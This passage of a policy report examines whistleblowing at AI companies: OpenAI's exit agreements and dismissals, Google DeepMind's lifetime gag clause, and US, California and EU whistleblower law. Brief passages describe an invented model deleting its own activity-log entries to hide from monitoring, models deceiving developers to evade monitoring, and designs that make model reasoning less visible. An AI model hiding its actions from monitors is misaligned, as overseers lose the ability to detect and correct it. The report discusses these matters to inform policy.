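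Gebru's supporters at Google replied that the company regularly approved papers at a day's notice, and that reviewers normally checked for sensitive information, not gaps in the literature. If they were right, Google applied an existing rule unusually strictly to a paper that criticised its own products, though Dean could still have been right about the gaps. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised for the way her departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. The paper was still published at a conference in March 2021, but by then Google had lost one of the people best placed to raise such concerns internally.

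Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes the case as an example of a common pattern. A technology company sets up a team to study harms, its executives gradually lose interest, and some team members speak out. The company then disbands the team and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The non-disparagement terms described earlier threatened people's earned equity even after they had left OpenAI. The threat was powerful because equity can make up much of an AI researcher's pay. It was also hard to discover because the agreements forbade people from revealing that the agreements existed.

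After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman promised to fix them. *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary from that month, criticises Altman for at first offering help only to former employees who contacted him privately. A former employee who wanted to speak critically of him would have had to ask him for permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), OpenAI announced within days that it would not enforce the clause.

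In July 2024 whistleblowers took the dispute to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writing that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff who took concerns to federal authorities. They also said the agreements made staff give up their legal right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from reporting concerns to the authorities, as Transformer notes, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules that it imposed on its suppliers.

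In their open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted, the thirteen current and former staff asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not take away earned pay or equity because of such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
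3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee.

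OpenAI has since met some of these requests. It dropped the exit clause, and its staff can report anonymously. Their reports go to Compliance, though, and reach the board only if Compliance passes them on. OpenAI protects reports to government bodies but has not promised the same for reports to an independent organisation. It has also not agreed to tolerate employees publishing confidential information. Few companies would, because an employee could decide on her own that the other processes had failed, and competitors would read whatever she published.

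### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years after OpenAI's reversal, researchers in London revealed that Google DeepMind had its own lasting ban on criticism. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch raised the problem in a formal disclosure in September and says nothing changed.

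Liguori's interview led current staff to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984". One told The Washington Post that the public often learned about harms from AI only because employees spoke out, according to NDTV.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires would no longer forbid them from criticising Google after they leave, though they still may not disparage the company while they work there. Existing contracts have not changed, and Google has not said whether it will amend them. The company says staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

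Existing staff therefore still have the ban in their contracts and depend on an assurance that Google could withdraw. UK law voids any contract term that would stop a protected disclosure, so Google probably could not have enforced the clause against someone who revealed a crime or a danger to health. But many criticisms reveal neither. An employee may object to Google working with armies, for example, without knowing of any broken law. An unenforceable clause can also keep people quiet if they are unsure of their rights or cannot afford to test them in court, and one employee suspected that Google intended this.

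Kirsch reported the clause internally in September and says he got no result. Google responded within about two weeks of the publicity in October. The company may already have been reviewing its contracts, since it said only that the change for new hires was recent. But staff who saw this could reasonably conclude that going to the press works faster than reporting internally.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

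Dismissals are harder for outsiders to judge than contracts because personnel files are private. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what they had allegedly leaked.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing it, then looked for a reason to dismiss him. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his claim that the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz warns that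 this is only one side of the story, but notes that OpenAI had not responded more than a week later.

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang began with the written reasoning that researchers read to monitor models. In summer 2026 some AI company staff discussed designs that would reason for longer but write less of that reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, and by August he and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed the similar proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

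Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR was not getting enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. All three also posted publicly about AI safety. According to The Standard, Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

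On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called them into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

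Each of the three gives a different account of the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, and reported it immediately.

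The Indian Express (2026) quotes Korbak's post in full, and Financial Express gives Wang's account of the inbox.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied mishandling information and wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak or to work with outside experts. They argued that the investigation of the break-in was unprecedented and that OpenAI had improvised its procedures. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to give outside safety organisations access.

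OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the letter that the whole industry should keep models' reasoning readable. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

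OpenAI's later answers made the reasons for the firings less clear. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. OpenAI has not revealed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or what the larger breach of trust was. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source.

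### Retaliation or confidentiality?

These facts fit either explanation fairly well. If OpenAI was only protecting its secrets, it would be expected to respond to a leak by investigating people who knew the suspected leaker and refusing to describe what it was trying to keep secret. But it could also have used a leak inquiry to get rid of three critics, with privacy as an excuse not to explain.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. The suspicion is reasonable, but one inquiry can uncover several different breaches, and a company worried about leaks might well hold the meetings at the same time. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its secrets, as the arrest over the recording device soon showed. And disappearing messages can destroy evidence an investigator needs,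 even if Korbak is right that they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

All three were outspoken about safety. How suspicious that is depends on whom OpenAI investigated. Suppose 100 employees had used Signal with outsiders, ten of them were outspoken critics, and OpenAI chose three at random to dismiss. The chance that all three would be critics is (10 × 9 × 8) / (100 × 99 × 98), or less than one in a thousand. But if investigators looked only at twelve people who had messaged Greenblatt, a safety researcher, and ten of them were critics, the chance rises to (10 × 9 × 8) / (12 × 11 × 10), or about 55 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that an honest inquiry could easily end with the dismissal of three critics if it began with a safety researcher's contacts.

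The two motives can coexist. OpenAI may have found a real breach of its rules and punished it more severely because of who was responsible. Gebru's supporters made much the same complaint about Google's two-week rule.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. If dozens of employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had also dismissed, for similar conduct, people who had never criticised it. The comparison should cover what people shared as well as which app they used, since sending a model's design over Signal is much more serious than using it to arrange lunch.

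Dated records would also help. Access logs might show that investigators suspected the three for opening a document about Astra shortly before the article appeared. Emails might instead show that an executive suggested their names after an argument about METR. Comparing OpenAI's written permission for Balesni with what he sent Greenblatt would show whether he exceeded it. Wang's requests to the IT team would confirm or contradict her account of the inbox. The three say they received no written explanation, so even they cannot check the company's findings against their own records.

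A court, a regulator or an independent investigator could read the records in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The twenty House Democrats tried to get some of the same evidence by letter, asking what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a fireable offence, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. According to Constantin, they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

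The dismissals could make OpenAI's internal channel less useful, whatever the company's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Some of that fear may arise because the Global Security Investigations team, which OpenAI lists among the places where staff can report misconduct, also questioned the three researchers about their phones.

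### Clearer rules for talking to outsiders

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic partly did this in October 2026, when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine, among other things, whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of them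 will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers objected that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company says it worked out the terms with the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

Under its terms, Apollo may publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer like Ruth told an assessor about her two results, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

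Anthropic's rule would protect her better in one respect, because she would know in advance what she was allowed to say. But its exclusions include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. An employee who worried, as Balesni and Korbak did, that a new design would hide a model's reasoning would still have to keep the details inside the company.

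## Whistleblower law in the United States

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of the AI work that worries insiders is legal. For example, no federal law forbids a company from releasing a model after two bad test results out of forty, so an engineer who reported the results might have no violation to cite. The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about this gap, and Congress has not closed it.

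The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. But the Act only protects government employees. Employees of private companies have to rely on state law and federal statutes about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

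### Existing protections

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's law matters most to their staff. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry, forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct it. The employee is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation.

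*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out two weaknesses in this section. The section doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), or dangers that break no law. Ruth could use the section if she reasonably thought that the model's requests to the hospital's server were illegal, but not if she only thought that the next release was unsafe.

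Finance has a stronger rule against silencing people. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, nobody may impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that forbids such contact, even if the agreement never silences anyone, and the commission can act without a whistleblower suing first. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the commission brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They also cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

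Securities law can help some AI staff. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the example of a publicly traded company that breaks securities law when marketing its technology or seeking investors for it. An employee could therefore report that her company had lied to investors about its safety tests. But if the company had told investors the truth about a dangerous model, she would have nothing to report under securities law.

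### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to deal with this gap at frontier developers. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies have probably crossed it since with newer models, but companies often keep their computing figures secret.

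The new protections in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the duty to notify employees of their rights, apply to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5, and can now report more violations under it because SB 53 created new duties for their employers. The bill's text does not support two published descriptions of its coverage. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that the law protects employees and contractors, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers to notify all employees of their rights.

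| Provision | Who can use it | What they can report | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause |
| Section 1107.1(a) | Covered employees of a frontier developer | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | Reasonable cause |
| Section 1107.1(e), the anonymous internal channel | Covered employees of a large frontier developer | The same two things | Good faith |

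None of these rows includes contractors. An earlier version of the bill included them, but amendments removed them, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. LawAI notes that a contractor who works full time for one company might still persuade a court that he is an employee.

It is less clear which employees are covered. Critical safety incidents include harm from a stolen model, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone who protects a model's weights from theft is arguably managing the risk of such an incident. A narrower reading would cover only the safety team, or only those on it who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

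A covered employee can report a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

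These conditions exclude some very serious harms. A cyberattack that criminals direct a model to carry out does not count under the second heading, however much damage it does. LawAI adds that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through many separate accidents without any single accident reaching the threshold. An employee who notices a new kind of danger may also have no good way to estimate whether it could kill 30 people or 300.

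The law's new duties may therefore be more useful to employees than its catastrophic-risk provision. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, any employee can report a violation of the law without estimating how many people might die. A company can make this harder by writing a vague framework, since it only has to comply with what it wrote.

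Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general also runs a hotline. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, although that office accepts incident reports from the public. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told the office about a violation, but an employee who reported a danger that broke no law might have no protection. The list also leaves out journalists and outside safety organisations. For the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, the law would probably not have protected anything they told such organisations, though it might cover warnings they gave their managers.

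The good faith standard requires that Ruth honestly believes what she reports. The reasonable cause standard also requires that the facts she had could lead a reasonable person in her position to believe it. If she misreads a log because she did not check which model produced it, she can still use the anonymous channel, since she was honest. But if her managers work out who she is and demote her, she may have no claim under SB 53, because a careful engineer would have checked.

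When someone reports a problem through the channel, the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. OpenAI's written policy lets its Compliance team decide which safety concerns reach the board, so the law gives covered employees who use the channel a route to the board that does not depend on that team's decision.

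### Proving retaliation in California

An employee who sues under SB 53 first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the action the company took against her. The burden then shifts to the company, which holds the personnel records. It has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons even without the report.

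In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her concerns qualified for protection, the timing would help her show that they contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then need strong evidence for its own account. But they might not qualify, because harm to children who use a chatbot is unlikely to be a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. She would probably have to show that she had reported a violation of some other law.

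A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. In deciding, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. An employee who wins may recover her legal fees. The state's own penalty is much weaker. According to LawAI, the Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

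A successful report may also achieve little, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the dangerous activity is legal, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. The attorney general can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports reviewed. Until then, outsiders have no official count of how many employees have used the law.

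### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would cover many more people. It applies to current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays them for work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. Grassley's original bill already included contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

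The bill protects reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. OpenAI's staff could have relied on this provision when they complained that foreign governments might obtain the company's secrets. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

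Koch and two of his co-authors on that article also worked on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which supports the bill but recommends that Congress delete the words about an appropriate response. The analysis argues that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that it had met its obligations. Courts might need years to work out what counts as appropriate, since no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase.

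Those words have some merit because they give a company that is already fixing a problem some assurance that employees will not report it outside the company merely because they would have fixed it differently. The whistleblower also needs only a reasonable belief that the company's conduct meets the definition, which makes the double burden lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. But the bill may protect an employee's first internal warning less well than her second. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it, the company has not yet had time to respond, so on a literal reading there is no failure for her to report.

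Under the bill, people could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report internally to a supervisor or to someone they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. As in California, the list does not include the press. The bill protects only lawful acts, so an employee who hacked into a colleague's account to collect evidence could lose protection.

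Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. If a company dismissed a researcher who earned $300,000 a year and she won after a year without work, she would get $600,000 in back pay, plus interest. If the company had also cancelled $2 million of her shares, it is unclear whether she would get them back, because the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add equity to the bill, along with protection for employees whose visas depend on their jobs and fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

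Employees could not sign these rights away, and a company could not force them into private arbitration before they sought relief. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already reported, not researchers whom an NDA discourages from reporting. SB 53 addresses this more directly for covered employees by forbidding frontier developers from making such contracts. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a similar ban to the federal bill, modelled on the SEC's rule.

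### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

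According to Legal 500, Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the original bill by unanimous consent before senators left to campaign in the midterm elections. This procedure is fast, but a single senator can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The bill was still pending in November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

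Two AI bills other than Grassley's met objections in the same few weeks. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by Senator John Kennedy to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). In contrast, the Congressional Record shows that the Senate took up a separate bill, on retaliation against whistleblowers at federal contractors, without objection.

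### Four cases under both texts

These invented examples show how SB 53 and the federal bill differ. In each, the person works in California and the federal bill has become law in its present form.

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model her company uses internally has been deleting entries from its activity log to hide them from the monitoring software. She is almost certainly a covered employee. If the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, the company has 15 days to report it to the state, and she can report the company if it does not. To report the company before that deadline, she would need reasonable cause to connect the missing log entries to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which could be difficult. If the model had behaved this way only in a test designed to provoke deception, the company would have no incident to report. The federal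 bill would not require her to estimate deaths, but she would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had not dealt with it properly. If her managers had opened an investigation but kept using the model, a court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

Suppose a contractor finds the same deleted entries while testing the model for an hourly fee, and the company ends his contract when he complains. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects him unless he can show that he was an employee. The federal bill would protect him either way, but it would not help an evaluator at a nonprofit such as METR if the developer gave the nonprofit access without paying for the work, because the developer would not count as the evaluator's employer. The developer could then cut off access in response to an unwelcome finding. Gitau and colleagues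 propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

If Ruth gives her logs to a journalist, neither text protects her, even if the resulting article is entirely true. The federal bill would protect her if she gave the same information to a member of Congress, who could ask questions in public. If she did both, the company could argue that it dismissed her for talking to the journalist, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without her report to Congress. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Companies' worry about trade secrets is strongest for public disclosure, because nobody can take back a secret once it is published. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers have to weigh companies'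 legitimate interest in their secrets, though it finds SB 53 too weak.

In the last case, an employee believes that her company's model gives hospitals wrong drug doses and could kill ten patients. Her managers refuse to change it. Ten deaths are too few for SB 53's catastrophic-risk provision, and even a hundred would not qualify, because a dosing mistake is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, such as a rule on medical devices. Otherwise, California law would not protect her. The federal bill fits her case well because the danger is specific, it concerns public health, and the company has declined to act.

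### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

She would also be better off in New York. The state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers independent contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person. An employee normally has to try to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds safety duties for large frontier developers. Section 740 would protect an employee who reported a breach of those duties, because the breach would violate the law.

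Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report activities by their employer that they believe in good faith pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if those activities are legal. The Act covers reports of state-law violations too, so it would apply to breaches of any duties that SB 315, an Illinois AI measure, places on developers. The federal bill's "AI violations" include only breaches of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws, because otherwise that part of the bill would not help someone who reported a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

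State protections could shrink if Congress or the courts decided that federal law overrides them (preemption). *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order President Trump signed that month, which told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The administration argued that companies needed one national framework rather than varying state rules to keep up with China. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block the states. The order does not repeal SB 53, so the government would have to win in court or persuade Congress to override it.

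Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a proposal in Congress, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes whistleblower protections. It would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, and would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

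General laws such as section 1102.5 and section 740 would probably survive federal preemption, because they apply to every industry. SB 53's safety duties would be an obvious target, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. Its whistleblower provisions are harder to classify, since they regulate employment but apply only to companies that develop frontier models. Even if those provisions survived, California's employees would lose much of what they can now report. An engineer could still use section 1102.5, but her company would no longer break state law by ignoring its own safety framework. Whether she ended up worse off would depend on how well the federal act protected her. Grassley's bill, by contrast, contains no clause that would displace state law.

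### Whether protections and rewards work

Most evidence on whistleblower law comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, left under pressure or had significantly different responsibilities after coming forward.

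Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This reward is often available in health care because the government pays for much of American health care. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The study found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. However, health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered.

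The finding about employees probably applies fairly well to AI. Insiders revealed frauds because they had information that auditors and regulators lacked, and outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than about a company's accounts. The finding about rewards is harder to apply. A fraud has usually already happened and left records, and the government can pay the whistleblower out of the money it recovers. A warning about a dangerous model may concern something that never happens, and if the company acts on the warning, there may be no fine to share. A large reward could also tempt people to report weak evidence, which would make the unilateralist's curse worse.

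Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers rewards, and rewards based on SB 53's penalties would be small. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. SB 53's maximum penalty for breaking its safety and transparency rules is $1 million per violation, so a similar scheme would pay at most $300,000 for one violation. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has penalties of up to $1 million a day. At the same percentages, a 100-day violation that drew the maximum penalty would pay a whistleblower between $10 million and $30 million, which would compensate most researchers for losing their jobs.

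Protection against retaliation has a mixed record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was meant to protect employees who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. SB 53 and the federal bill could leave similar gaps, because SB 53 doesn't define the "responsible" employees it protects and the federal bill covers only people paid by the developer they report.

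## Whistleblower law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An AI researcher in Paris can report directly to a regulator and sometimes to the press, whereas neither California's SB 53 nor the pending federal bill in the United States protects disclosures to journalists. But EU law protects her only if she is reporting a breach of EU law, and some very risky research doesn't breach any. British law also protects people who report some dangers that are legal.

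### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union protects whistleblowers through *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so a French employee relies mainly on French law, which can protect whistleblowers more than the Directive does but not less. In their guide to the Directive for AI staff, Koivula and Koch report that every member state had passed such a law by July 2025. However, in 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the protection against retaliation.

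The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, suppliers' staff, former employees and job applicants. A contractor who tests models for an hourly fee would qualify, although California's law does not cover them. The breach can also be at another organisation that the person deals with through work, so an evaluator at a European nonprofit could report a developer that had given the nonprofit free access to a model. The federal bill in the United States would not protect that evaluator.

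A breach is an unlawful act in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, public health, privacy and network security, or an act that defeats the purpose of the rules in those areas. To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. She is still protected if she turns out to be wrong, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

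She can report in three ways:

- **Internally.** Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and tell the whistleblower within a further three months what they are doing about it.
- **To a public authority.** She does not have to report internally first. The authority must also normally acknowledge her report within seven days, and it has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
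- **Publicly.** The law protects her if she has already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

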